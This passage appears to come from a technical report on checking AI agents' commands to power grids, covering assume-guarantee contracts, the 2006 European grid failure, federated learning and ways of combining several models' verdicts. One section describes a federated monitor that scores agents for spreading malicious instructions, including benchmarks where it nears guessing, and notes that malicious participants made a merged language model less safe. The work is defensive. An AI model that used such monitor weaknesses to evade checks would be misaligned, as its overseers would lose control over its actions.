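The main remedy is for each party to state what its check relies on. An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component's own behaviour. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, link the need for such contracts to the car and aircraft industries, where manufacturers had begun to buy whole subsystems from suppliers and more design errors went unnoticed until assembly.

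In their definition, a component satisfies its contract if everything it can do while the assumption holds is within the guarantee. If the assumption fails, the component may do anything. In the running example, the neighbouring region might guarantee that none of its lines will overload, assuming that no more than 100 megawatts enters across the border. The regional operator guarantees that opening line 12 will send at most 80 megawatts across. The two can now check the command together without showing each other their models.

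Local proofs add up to a global one if five conditions hold:

- Each party has proved that its own part satisfies its contract.
- Every assumption follows from another party's guarantee, or from something known about the outside world.
- No assumption depends, directly or through other contracts, on the guarantee it supports.
- The guarantees together imply the safety specification.
- All the guarantees can be true at once.

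The last condition is easy to overlook. Each of the three towns could guarantee that exactly one of its lines is on, even though no state of the lines satisfies all three guarantees. In Delahaye and Caillaud's formalism, the three components combined would then have no possible behaviour. Such a system satisfies every contract, so the proof would succeed without showing anything about the actual towns.

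Contracts also make local models easier to update. Delahaye and Caillaud show that one contract can replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. If the neighbour finds it can accept 120 megawatts instead of 100, nobody else has to repeat a proof. If it can accept only 70, its contract now assumes more, and the operator's plan to send 80 needs a new check.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents that act through software tools. It uses the same three parts as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which are a world model, a specification and a verifier. Each tool's description lists the relevant changes the tool can make, a contract sets the constraints, and the system checks a proof before running the operation the agent requested. Separate modules can supply some of the guarantees, so the formal model can deal mainly with the quantities the contract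 mentions. The formal model doesn't need to represent how the agent reasons.

### Circular promises

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the simplest rule for combining contracts. If one component always keeps its output within a limit, and a second component is safe whenever its input is within that limit, the two are safe together. This rule covers effects in only one direction, so it isn't enough for a power grid, where components affect each other.

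Suppose the operator guarantees that the hospital's voltage will stay above 90% as long as the hospital's demand stays below 5 megawatts, and the hospital guarantees that its demand will stay below 5 megawatts as long as the voltage stays above 90%. If the voltage is 85% and the demand is 6 megawatts, neither party has broken its contract, because both assumptions have failed. The two contracts therefore don't prove that the voltage will stay above 90%.

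Circular reasoning becomes sound if there is a delay. Suppose both quantities start within their limits, and each party guarantees that its output will stay within its limit for one step longer than its input does. Since both are within their limits at the first step, both will be at the second, and so on for every later step. *A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method* (2024) includes a rule for such cases and applies it to two components, one of them a delay, that rely on each other's outputs.

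The argument works for promises that a limit will never be broken, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. If the operator promises to restore the supply once the generator has started, and the hospital promises to start the generator once the supply is back, each can wait forever for the other without breaking its promise.

Someone also has to choose the limits. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) notes that designing contracts, especially circular ones, is much harder than using existing ones. As with errors in a joined simulation, no limit will work if disturbances do not shrink as they pass back and forth between two regions. The paper's method is for subsystems that affect each other only weakly, and neighbouring grids sometimes affect each other more strongly than that.

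### Adding up the risks

Most guarantees about the real world hold only with some probability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine such guarantees for agents based on language models. Its example is a robot that a caregiver sends to check on people in Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before the robot observes anything, one check compares its plan with the instructions and the rules, such as not disturbing people during rest periods. A second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is certified to act in the building as it is now, and cancels the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there. A third controls the robot's movements while it acts. The guarantee from each check serves as the assumption for the next.

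They argue that no single check could do all three jobs, because the information they need arrives at different times. This is a good reason to use different models for different stages, and contracts let each stage keep its own kind of model. But one company could run all three checks, so the models don't need different owners for this reason.

Suppose that for each of three checks, the chance that its assumption holds but its guarantee fails is at most 1%. If everything the first check assumes is true, the chance of any failure is at most the sum of these risks, 3%, even if the failures are related. Delahaye and Caillaud show that if the contracts' random inputs are separate and independent, the probabilities of success can be multiplied instead, which gives 0.99³, or 97.03% rather than 97%. The difference hardly matters for three models, but for fifty, adding gives a maximum risk of 50%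 and multiplying gives about 39%. To keep the sum to at most 1%, each of the fifty would need a risk of at most 0.02%, so a federation with many members has to set a very strict standard for each one.

The 3% covers only failures that occur while the assumptions hold. If 110 megawatts cross the border instead of 100, the neighbour's contract no longer applies, and the local figures put no limit on the risk. An assumption about the outside world that fails 5% of the time would raise the total to 8%. If its failure rate is unknown, the total cannot be calculated. Bensalem and colleagues likewise treat every later guarantee as void once the robot leaves the conditions it is certified for. Their design tests for this and then restricts the plan or hands control to a person. Estimating the probabilities from records that are not independent and extending the method to several agents are still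 open problems, and both would arise in a grid with an agent in each region.

### The European grid failure of 4 November 2006

One of Europe's largest power failures began with a planned switch-off that the neighbouring operators had checked against models of their own grids. The official account is the *Final Report* of UCTE, the association that then represented the grid operators of continental Europe.

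A German shipyard asked the grid operator E.ON Netz to switch off a 380-kilovolt line with two circuits at 1 a.m. on 5 November so that a cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, could pass under it on the way down the river Ems to the sea. E.ON Netz found that its network would still meet the N−1 criterion, meaning it could withstand the loss of any one further element. The two neighbouring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, found that their own grids would be heavily loaded but secure. The operators also agreed to reduce the power that traders could send from E.ON Netz's area to the Netherlands by 350 megawatts during the switch-off.

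On 3 November, the shipyard asked to move the switch-off three hours earlier, to ten in the evening on 4 November. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed after a new analysis of its own network, but didn't tell the neighbours until seven on the evening of the switch-off. By then, the trading rules no longer allowed the same reduction in cross-border flows. At about half past nine, RWE calculated that its grid would still be secure, and both neighbours agreed to the switch-off. E.ON Netz's staff wrongly judged from experience, without a calculation, that their own network would meet the N−1 criterion.

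The switch-off pushed more than 600 megawatts onto a line between Landesbergen, at E.ON Netz's end, and Wehrendorf, at RWE's. The two operators agreed on how much current the line could carry continuously, but their protection settings were different:

| | E.ON Netz's end | RWE's end |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous capacity | 2,000 amperes | 2,000 amperes |
| Highest current the operator accepted | 2,550 amperes, for up to an hour | 1,995 amperes |
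| Current at which the line disconnects automatically | 3,000 amperes | 2,100 amperes |

According to E.ON Netz, its control-room staff did not know the settings at RWE's end. RWE said it had supplied them, most recently in September 2003, and it also mentioned them by telephone that evening. Shortly after ten, the current rose past RWE's warning level of 1,795 amperes, and RWE asked E.ON Netz to act urgently. E.ON Netz's staff had no time to calculate the effect of a change. They connected two busbars, the heavy conductors that join the lines in a substation, expecting this to lower the current by about 80 amperes. The line disconnected two seconds later. Later simulations showed that connecting the busbars had raised the current by 67 amperes.

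Other lines then overloaded one after another, and within about 16 seconds the grid had split into three parts. The western part had lost nearly 9,000 megawatts of imports, and its frequency fell from 50 hertz to about 49. This caused another 10,900 megawatts of generation to disconnect, much of it from wind turbines. To stop the fall, operators' systems cut off about 17,000 megawatts of demand, almost all of it automatically. More than 15 million households lost power. The operators reconnected the three parts after 38 minutes and restored normal conditions everywhere in less than two hours.

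A contract would have exposed the mismatch between the two ends of the line. E.ON Netz assumed in its procedures that the line could carry 2,550 amperes for an hour, but RWE's equipment would keep it connected only up to 2,100. Comparing these two numbers requires no simulation. RWE had sent its number three years earlier, but the approval did not depend on anyone using it. The neighbours had also based their original approvals on a particular time and level of trade, so under a contract, moving the switch-off would have cancelled those approvals automatically. A contract would not have replaced the N−1 calculation that E.ON Netz left out, though a gate that required that calculation could have blocked the command.

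UCTE also concluded that local responsibility had worked well once the failure began, because each operator's automatic defences helped to prevent a blackout across Europe. UCTE was judging its own members, but these defences did act within seconds and without central instructions. Restoration went less well. Several attempts to reconnect the three parts of the grid failed because each operator saw only some of it. UCTE recommended that operators simulate failures outside their own areas and share a live view of the whole system.

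### Building one European model from many

European grid operators now combine their models before checking them. A 2015 EU regulation, quoted in an application by TenneT (2017), required them to define common scenarios, individual grid models and a process for merging these into a Common Grid Model. Each operator describes its own network and expected flows, and a regional centre joins the descriptions into one network, without any training. The operators keep the local facts up to date, and a check on the combined model can follow power around a loop that crosses several borders.

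An older version of this process runs every day. Coreso and TSCNET (2026), the two regional centres for central Europe, explain that operators send their models for the next day by six in the evening. The centres combine them and simulate the loss of individual elements. At nine, the operators discuss the results by telephone and agree on remedies. The process usually ends by ten. Further runs follow every hour on the day itself. In 2025, the centres produced combined models and security analyses for every hour required.

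That process uses a data format too limited to represent all the equipment in a modern grid efficiently. Operators are therefore moving to a more detailed standard, but the transition is going much less smoothly. In 2025, Coreso and TSCNET published only between 11% and 56% of the new short-term models on time, depending on the centre and the model's time horizon. A model could count as published even if some operators' networks were missing from it. Between 9% and 46% of the individual models that operators supplied ended up in a common model published on time. The centres did not use the new models in regional operations because the quality was too low and the regional processes were not ready.

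These figures look worse than those for earlier years partly because the centres stopped correcting the data by hand, to test whether the process could work without it. A check on an AI's commands would also have to work without manual correction. Results improved during the year, and by December the centres had reached their target of publishing 80% of day-ahead models on time. ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, had found similar problems a year earlier, as described in *Regional Coordination Centres' (RCC) reporting obligations in 2024* (2025). Many individual models were late or missing, and ACER judged that the overall robustness of the process "remains limited".

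Missing data explain only some of the failures. Coreso and TSCNET report that individual models sometimes cannot be included in the combined model even after passing validation, and that there is no single cause. Petty and Weisel described this difficulty with valid parts in theory, and here it arises among organizations that share a legal duty, a data standard and a long history of cooperation. Slides for the *System Operation European Stakeholder Committee* (2025) of ENTSO-E, the association that succeeded UCTE, list a slow data platform and mismatches in tool settings and reference inputs as problems. One remedy was to agree on five standard sets of settings for calculating power flows.

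For each period, two centres build the common model in parallel, so that one can replace the other. Coreso and TSCNET have shared one software tool since December 2024. This saves money, but when both are assigned to the same period, a fault in that tool could stop both, as one flight plan stopped both of NATS's systems. ACER wants centres to have their own tools that produce interchangeable results. It would also be a useful warning if two such tools disagreed.

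Plans for using the new models are becoming firmer. Central Europe has decided to use them for coordinated security analysis, according to the minutes of ENTSO-E's *90th System Operations Committee Meeting* (2026). In June, working groups were preparing a roadmap for services based on the new standard to start in 2028, according to ENTSO-E's *91st System Operations Committee Meeting* (2026). However, the centres had paused their software programme for coordinated security analysis in 2025 and had no confirmed timetable in early 2026.

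A gate could already check planned commands such as "open line 12" against hourly combined models like the older ones, but it would still depend on each operator to report its plans in time. On the evening before the 2006 failure, E.ON Netz sent the other operators a forecast for the next day that did not include the switch-off. Anyone who had combined the operators' models that night would have simulated a grid with the line still in service.

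## Training a shared model from experience that stays with its owners

European grid operators must send a description of their networks to a regional centre before the centre can build the common model. In federated learning, each party trains on its own records and sends only the results to be merged into one model.

### Averaging the updates

Google researchers introduced the method for phones, whose messages and photos are useful training data but often too private to collect. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, described a repeating cycle:

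1. A server sends the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights, to some or all of the parties.
2. Each party adjusts the weights to fit its own records better.
3. Each party sends its adjusted weights to the server.
4. The server averages them, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

Parties with more records count for more. If party k has n_k of the n records, and its training produces the weights w_k, the new model is

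w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + … + (n_K/n)w_K.

For example, if a utility with 3,000 switching records sets one weight to 0.30 and a utility with 1,000 records sets it to 0.50, the server sets it to 0.35.

If every party takes part and makes only one small adjustment per round, the average of their adjustments is exactly the adjustment that training on the pooled records would make, but this takes many rounds. McMahan and colleagues let each party make many adjustments before averaging, which reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The extra local training also makes the result differ from that of pooled training.

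### How an average can be wrong for everyone

Suppose two utilities with the same number of records train a model that has a single weight, which represents how much the load on a neighbouring line changes when a certain type of line opens. The load rises by 20 percentage points in the east but falls by 20 in the west, where the network has a different layout, so the average change is zero.

An agent in the east proposes to open a line while the neighbouring line is at 85% of its rating. The merged model predicts no change, so the check passes the command and the neighbouring line's load rises to 105%. In the west, a neighbouring line is already at 105%, and opening a line would bring it down to 85%. The merged model again predicts no change, so the check blocks the command. Each utility's own model was right, but the merged model caused a false pass in the east and a false block in the west.

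Pooling the records would not help here, because one weight cannot represent two layouts. The model would need another input that describes the layout.

Averaging can also ruin a model even when the parties' models make the same predictions. Neural networks multiply their inputs by one weight after another. Suppose both utilities find that 36% of a line's power moves to its neighbour, but one network computes this as 0.6 × 0.6 and the other as (−0.6) × (−0.6). Averaging each weight across the two networks gives zero, so the merged model predicts that no power moves. McMahan and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they averaged two networks for reading handwritten digits that had started from different random weights. When both networks started from the same weights, the average was better than either one. This is why every party starts each round from the same model.

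Models that start out identical move apart during local training if the parties' data differ, an effect researchers call "client drift". Suppose two utilities have the same number of records, but the share of power that moves is 0.2 at the first and 0.6 at the second. If the first utility's operations involved three times as much power, each of its records counts nine times as much in an ordinary least-squares fit, so pooled training gives (9 × 0.2 + 0.6)/10, or 0.24. If each utility instead trains until its own fit is perfect and the server then averages the two values, the result is 0.40. More rounds do not help, because each utility returns to its own value every time.

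Differences in how much data each site has seem to matter less than differences in the kind of data. In *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (2026), eight sites trained a model on brain scans. The model did better when one site had a lot of data and several had little than when all eight had equal amounts, and it performed almost as well as a model trained on pooled data.

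### Averaged and pooled training compared

The accuracy lost by averaging models instead of pooling data depends heavily on the task. In the medical benchmark *Med-MMFL* (2026), federated and pooled training usually differed by less than 1.5%, but pooled training was nearly 7% more accurate on one set of chest X-rays. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) compared the two on five small datasets, with clients whose data differed moderately. Federated training lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.8% on one dataset, but from 85.1% to 74.8% on another. In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), on recognizing people's activities, the averaged model scored 0.81, 0.08 below pooled training.

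Even a small loss of accuracy can change decisions. *FedRSPO+* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Wang, 2026) studies parties that use a shared model's predictions to choose the cheapest plan within their own constraints. When two plans cost nearly the same, a tiny change in the predictions can switch the choice to a completely different plan. A verifier has a similar weakness near its limits, where a change in the prediction from 99% to 101% of a limit turns a pass into a failure.

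Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, isolated the effect of unlike data. Using simulated engines, they had four airlines train a model that predicts how many more cycles an engine will last. Pooled training beats training alone by some margin, and they measured how much of that margin each method recovered. When the airlines' engines were alike, plain averaging recovered 85.9%. They then gave two airlines engines with faults only in the compressor, and the other two engines with faults in the compressor or the fan. Plain averaging now did slightly worse than training alone, so they tried several remedies:

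| Method | What changes | Margin recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Nothing | −0.7% |
| Reweighting | The server favours models that detect faults well | 10.4% |
| Proximal training | Each party pays a penalty for moving far from the shared model | 21.0% |
| Clustered models | The server looks for groups of similar parties, and final layers stay local | 66.9% |
| Personalized models | Parties share most of the network but keep their own final layers | 69.9% |

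Penalizing drift recovered only about a fifth of the margin, so drift was evidently not the main problem. A single set of final layers could not fit both types of fleet. The clustering result is weak evidence about clustering, because the method put all four airlines in one group every time. The 70% for personalization is somewhat inflated, because each personalized model was tested only on its own airline's type of engine, whereas the models trained alone were each tested on both types. In a harder test with six flight conditions, the advantage of personalization over plain averaging shrank from 2.9 cycles to 0.7.

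*Fed-BAC* (2026) provides better evidence for clustering. On a standard image-recognition test, making the clients' data less alike lowered the accuracy of a single averaged model from 57.5% to 49.3%. The same change raised the accuracy of clustered models from about 74% to 85%, probably in part because a client with only a few kinds of image has an easier task. In the example of the two utilities, one cluster for each layout would remove both errors.

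Personalization can also work with medical records from many places. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) simulated a federation of 25 blood-donation centres with 54,446 blood counts. Personalized models did better than models each centre trained alone, and about as well as models trained on pooled data.

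These remedies can make predictions inconsistent. Once each utility has its own final layers, two neighbouring utilities may get different predictions for the line between them, and someone has to decide which one to use when checking an AI's actions.

### Records that end at a border

Most of these studies trained models to classify or estimate something. In *Understanding Trajectory Heterogeneity in Federated World Model Learning*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained world models to predict how intensive-care patients' measurements will change over the next 32 hours under a given course of treatment. They divided real hospital records among simulated owners according to how ill the patient was at the time, so a patient's records could pass from one owner to another if the patient got worse during a stay.

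In one version with 30 owners, plain averaging had 15% to 25% more error than pooled training, depending on the disease, although both had processed about the same number of training examples. Remedies for drift hardly helped. Proximal training reduced the error of plain averaging by an average of 0.56% across all versions, and several more elaborate methods increased it by 13% to 27%. The runs lasted only five rounds, with a tenth of the owners taking part in each, so longer training might narrow the gap.

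Dividing the records also broke up long sequences. Depending on the version, only 22% to 53% of the complete 32-hour sequences stayed with one owner. Because few owners took part, training used only 8% to 21% of them. But the missing sequences do not explain all of the error. Dividing patients into five levels of severity instead of three increased the error, especially for predictions one hour ahead, which need no long sequence. Owners had also lost part of each patient's history, and their patients differed more from one another.

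Power grids have the same kind of border. After a failure like the European one of 2006, an operator's records might show a sudden surge at the border and then its lines disconnecting, but not the switching operation elsewhere that started the failure. If no party's records contain both the cause and the effect, averaging cannot restore the connection between them, but a joined simulation can because its members exchange values while they run.

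### Sharing rules and where they hold

Averaging weights also gives no direct way to record that a rule holds for one party but not another. In *FedWorld*, Hou (2026) proposes that software agents exchange explicit rules about the effects of actions and keep track of where each rule holds. For example, when a support agent cancels an order that has already shipped, one shop gives a refund and another gives store credit. If most shops give refunds, a pooled rule will be wrong for the rest.

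Each party first turns its experience into abstract transition rules. A rule contains the type of action, the state before it, the conditions, the effect and any exceptions. A log entry about a particular customer's cancelled parcel might become "cancel order; already shipped; within 30 days; refund". The names, details and raw logs stay with the party.

A server then lines up rules that describe the same situation, and counts the parties whose experience supports or contradicts each one. It leaves out parties for which the situation cannot arise, so a shop that sells only downloads does not count against a rule about shipping. Each rule gets one of four scopes:

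- Shared: the rule applies to all the parties for which the situation can arise.
- Cluster: it applies to a group of parties, such as airlines with similar fare policies.
- Private: only the party that contributed it has evidence for it.
- Unresolved: the evidence does not settle the scope. The server keeps the rule, but no agent may act on it.

For a rule to be shared in the experiments, Hou required support from at least three parties and at least 60% of those eligible, with no more than 10% contradicting it. Suppose seven of ten eligible shops give refunds, two give credit and one has no experience of the situation. The refund rule has enough support, but 20% of the shops contradict it, so it would not be shared.

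If a party has a reliable rule of its own for a situation, its agent uses that rule regardless of what other parties have found. Otherwise, the agent looks for other parties' rules whose scope includes it. If there are none, it uses a rougher local estimate, or abstains if it has no estimate. This order keeps the majority from overriding a minority, but it also lets a party's mistakes persist. For example, if the regional operator has a wrong rule about line 12 and considers it reliable, other operators' experience will not correct it.

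Hou tested the method on two benchmarks. One simulates customer service, and Hou divided it among 11 clients with different policies, six in retail and five in airlines. The other simulates household chores in text and had 12 clients with different homes. Each method had to predict the exact effect of an action. In the table, a "gap" is a situation covered by other clients' rules but not by the client's own, and a "conflict" is one where the client's true rule differed from the majority's.

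| Method | Retail and airline: gaps | Retail and airline: conflicts | Household: gaps | Household: conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules only | 0.712 | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.653 |
| Naive pooling of rules | 0.794 | 0.556 | 0.724 | 0.431 |
| Pooling after matching similar rules | 0.812 | 0.611 | 0.752 | 0.493 |
| Central retrieval from all detailed records | 0.807 | 0.583 | 0.744 | 0.458 |
| FedWorld, with scope filtering | 0.836 | 0.722 | 0.786 | 0.681 |

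Naive pooling filled many gaps, but it also overwrote correct local knowledge. Where rules conflicted, it scored about 14 points lower than local rules in customer service and 22 points lower in the home. Scope filtering did best in all four columns. It lost less than one point where the client's rule agreed with the majority's, because it sometimes withheld a rule that would have been right. With the better predictions, agents completed 62.4% of the customer-service tasks, compared with 51.2% using local rules only, and 59.3% of the household tasks, compared with 44.7%.

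These results support tracking where each rule holds, but they do not show that federation beats centralization. The central baseline could search everyone's detailed records, but it had no scope filter, so it retrieved rules that were right for some other client. A central database that recorded each rule's scope could use the same filter, and nobody has compared such a database with FedWorld. FedWorld's server already collects every party's abstract rules in one place, and Cyc's developers used microtheories to track scope inside a single organization.

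Hou also assumes that effects are deterministic, so the same action under the same conditions always has the same effect. Suppose 20 hospitals have each lost grid power once, and the backup generator started at 19 of them. Only 5% contradict the rule that the generator starts, so the rule could become shared. A check that used it would treat a 5% risk of failure as zero. The method also does not yet handle actions that take time or situations that the agent can only partly observe, and switching operations on a grid often involve both.

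### When a scope filter is worth having

A filter that rejected every outside rule would do no damage, but it would fill no gaps either. Hou expresses the trade-off as

net gain = (1 − β)p₊ − αp₋.

Here p₊ is the share of cases in which the local prediction is wrong and another party has a rule that would correct it, and p₋ is the share in which the local prediction is right but an unsuitable outside rule could replace it. The filter withholds a fraction β of the useful rules and lets through a fraction α of the unsuitable ones.

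Suppose p₊ is 20% and p₋ is 10%. Without a filter, agents use all the useful rules and 90% of the unsuitable ones, for a net gain of 20 − 9 = 11 percentage points. A filter that withholds 15% of the useful rules and lets through 10% of the unsuitable ones raises the net gain to 17 − 1 = 16 points. If conflicts are rarer and p₋ is only 2%, the filter lowers the net gain slightly, from 18.2 points to 16.8. With these error rates, the filter helps when p₋ is above 3.75%.

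The formula gives broken predictions and missed corrections equal weight. In a safety check, replacing a correct local warning with another region's rule could cause a false pass, which may be much worse than a missed correction. If broken predictions were weighted ten times as heavily, the filter would be worth having whenever p₋ was above about 0.4%.

### A safety monitor trained by several operators

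Federated training has also produced a monitor that blocks AI agents' outputs. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this monitor, which is designed for teams of agents that message each other. A malicious instruction can spread through such a team, and each company sees only some of the attacks. The monitor is a small neural network that gives each agent a risk score based on the content of the messages and who sent them to whom. It is not a world model, because it does not predict the effects of actions, but it raises the same question of whether parties can learn together without pooling their records.

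Yu and colleagues simulated eight operators, two in each of four domains. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen unsafe case higher than a randomly chosen safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Domain | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through tools | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.673 | 0.662 |
| R-Judge | 0.797 | 0.798 |
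| AgentDojo | 0.589 | 0.619 |

The federated monitor scored within 0.03 of the pooled monitor in every domain. Monitors trained in only one domain did little better on average than guessing in the others, so operators gained a lot from learning together. But on AgentDojo, both the federated and pooled monitors were closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

The result also depended on how the server averaged. The standard formula, which weights operators by how much data they have, lowered the score on R-Judge to 0.713 and on AgentDojo to 0.519 but raised it on Agent-SafetyBench to 0.704. Yu and colleagues therefore gave each domain the same total weight. Whoever builds a model that checks actions must also decide how much a small region's errors should count relative to a large region's.

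Drift remained a problem when the operators' records differed greatly. In an extreme test within one domain, where half the operators had no unsafe examples, plain averaging scored 0.522 and proximal training 0.578, while pooled training stayed at about 0.7.

The monitor came much closer to matching pooled training than the patient models did. One likely reason is that each training episode was complete and belonged to one operator, whereas the patients' records were split between owners. The monitor was also trained for 40 rounds instead of five, with every operator taking part in each.

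### What the updates reveal

The updates that owners share can reveal some of what their records contain, even if the records themselves are never shared. McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model with a separate weight for each word. A user's update changes only the weights of words the user typed, so anyone who sees the update can list those words. If a grid model had a separate weight for line 12, a utility's update could show whether the utility had switched that line. The sum of many updates to a large neural network is harder to decode, though attacks are still possible.

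Sending numerical summaries of the records instead would not solve this. Yu and colleagues note that people can reconstruct text almost word for word from the summaries language systems commonly use, so their operators do not exchange them. FedWorld's rules are designed to be readable. They leave out customers' names, but a rule marked "private" reveals to the server how one company operates.

Cryptography can let the server learn only the total of the updates, and random noise can hide the influence of any one record. But noise tends to make the model less accurate, and encryption prevents inspection of each party's contribution, which matters because some contributions may be malicious. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe-FedLLM* that a merged language model became much less safe when a fifth of the participants were malicious.

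Storing data locally also does not settle who may use it or for how long. If a hospital's ethics approval expires halfway through a study, its computer may keep contributing to the model unless a control stops it. The platform in the blood-count study checks each centre's permission during training and refuses access if it cannot confirm that permission. Grid operators would need a similar control if a utility withdrew its consent, but stopping future updates would not remove what the merged model had already learned from that utility's records.

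## Combining the verdicts of several models

Averaging the weights of the eastern and western utilities' models hid their disagreement. A panel keeps its models separate and combines only their verdicts, so it can include models that don't fit into one joint description of the world, such as those of the three towns.

### Averaging and multiplying probabilities

Suppose the regional operator, its neighbour and the regulator each estimate the probability that opening line 12 will overload another line. They get 1%, 2% and 30%, and the specification allows at most 10%. The decision depends on the rule:

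| Rule | Combined probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 11% | block |
| Geometric average | 4.3% | pass |
| Multiplication, starting from even odds | 0.009% | pass |
| Multiplication, starting from a usual risk of 1% | 46% | block |
| Majority of verdicts | – | pass (two to one) |
| Veto by any member | – | block |

Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that a plain or weighted average of members' probabilities keeps any estimate they all share, and that the result for one event depends only on their estimates for that event. If there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted averages are the only rules for combining probabilities that have both properties.

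The weights have to be the same for every event, which is awkward for a federation of specialists because each should get more weight on its own subject. Suppose the operator puts the chance of a line failure at 10% and of a ward failure at zero, the hospital puts a line failure at zero and a ward failure at 10%, and the two failures cannot happen together. Trusting each party on its own subject gives each failure a 10% chance, so the chance of either should be 20%. But both parties put the chance of either at 10%, so any weighted average of their estimates is also 10%. A panel that wants to defer to the hospital about its wards therefore has to send those questions to the hospital instead of averaging the answers.

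Averaging can also make events look related when every model treats them as independent. If one model gives a storm and a generator fault a 10% chance each and treats them as independent, it gives both together a 1% chance. A second model that also treats them as independent but gives each a 50% chance gives both together a 25% chance. The averages are 30% for each event and 13% for both together, but independent events with 30% chances would occur together only 9% of the time.

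Geometric averaging, also called logarithmic pooling, takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results so they add up to one. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging log-odds. Its main advantage over a plain average is that the result is the same whether new evidence is applied to the members' estimates before the gate combines them or to the combined estimate afterward.

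If the models' weights stay fixed, averaging their probabilities and then updating on news can give a different answer from updating first and then averaging. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, doubt that this counts against averaging, because the news should also change each model's weight. If two equally weighted models gave a storm chances of 80% and 20%, and the storm arrives, their weights should become 0.8 and 0.2. Updating first and then averaging with these new weights gives the same answer as averaging with equal weights and then updating.

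The geometric rule has a serious weakness in a safety check because one very low estimate can outweigh all the others. If four models put the risk at 20% and a fifth puts it at one in a million, the plain average is 16% but the geometric average is 2%. If the fifth model gives harm a probability of exactly zero, perhaps because it leaves out the hospital, the combined probability is zero whatever the others predict.

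Multiplication suits models that have separate evidence. Suppose all three models started from a usual risk of 1%. The operator's evidence left the odds unchanged, the neighbour's doubled them and the regulator's raised them 42-fold. Together, the evidence raises the odds about 86-fold, which makes the risk 46%. If the same rule starts from even odds, the two low estimates count as strong evidence of safety, which is why the result was 0.009%. Multiplication also counts evidence twice if two models used the same measurements. Dietrich and List therefore favour geometric averaging when everyone has the same information and multiplication when nobody's information overlaps, but in most real panels the information partly overlaps.

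Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss preserving the disagreement by reporting the whole range from 1% to 30%. As with davidad's credal sets, a cautious verifier would then block the command, which has the same effect as a veto.

### Votes and vetoes

Suppose five models each miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If any one model can veto an action, a harmful action passes only when all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. The same rule wrongly blocks 22.6% of harmless actions (1 − 0.95⁵). Under a majority vote, a harmful action passes only if at least three models miss it.

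Now suppose that all five models miss the same 3% of harmful actions for a shared reason, such as an outdated line rating they all use. Each model still misses 10% in total, and its other misses are independent.

| Blocking verdicts needed to stop an action | False passes, independent errors | False passes, 3% shared | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (veto) | 0.001% | 3.00% | 22.6% |
| Two | 0.046% | 3.01% | 2.3% |
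| Three (majority) | 0.86% | 3.33% | 0.12% |

If the models' errors are independent, a majority lets through more than 800 times as many harmful actions as a veto does. With the shared error, the difference almost disappears, because no rule can stop an action that every member passes. The number of harmless actions that the veto wrongly blocks stays the same. For batches of 10,000 proposals, 100 of them harmful, replacing a majority with a veto would prevent about one false pass every three batches and add more than 2,200 false blocks to each batch.

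Requiring two blocking verdicts looks like a good compromise in this example. The right number depends on how harmful each of the two kinds of error is and how much the models' errors overlap. A dishonest member could exploit any of these rules. Some vetoes should be absolute, such as the repair contractor's when its crew is working on the line, because the other models' verdicts are not evidence about the crew.

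### Majorities that contradict themselves

A panel may have to vote on several linked questions, especially if it must give reasons for its decisions. Suppose opening line 12 does harm only if a neighbouring line trips and the hospital's generator then fails:

| Model | Will the line trip? | Will the generator fail? | Will there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | yes | no | no |
| Neighbour | no | yes | no |
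| Regulator | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's answers are consistent. The panel would pass the command while recording that both conditions for harm hold. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a more extreme case with three conditions. If each of three members rejects a different condition, every condition is accepted two to one, yet all three members reject the conclusion. In a safety check, the command would then pass even if any member could veto it, because no member would conclude that it is harmful.

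They proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives a later version of the theorem. When the questions are sufficiently connected, only a rule that always follows one particular member can meet four requirements:

- It works for any consistent answers the members may give.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.
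- It decides each question only from the members' answers to that question.
- It accepts any answer that all the members give.

The usual solution is to drop the third requirement, vote on each condition and derive the conclusion from the results. In the table, this blocks the command. The method is less cautious when harm can arise in either of two ways. If one model predicts harm only by the first route, another predicts harm only by the second, and the last predicts no harm, each route is rejected two to one, and the gate passes a command that two of the three models predict will cause harm. A cautious gate could use votes on both the conditions and the conclusion, and block the command if either method would block it.

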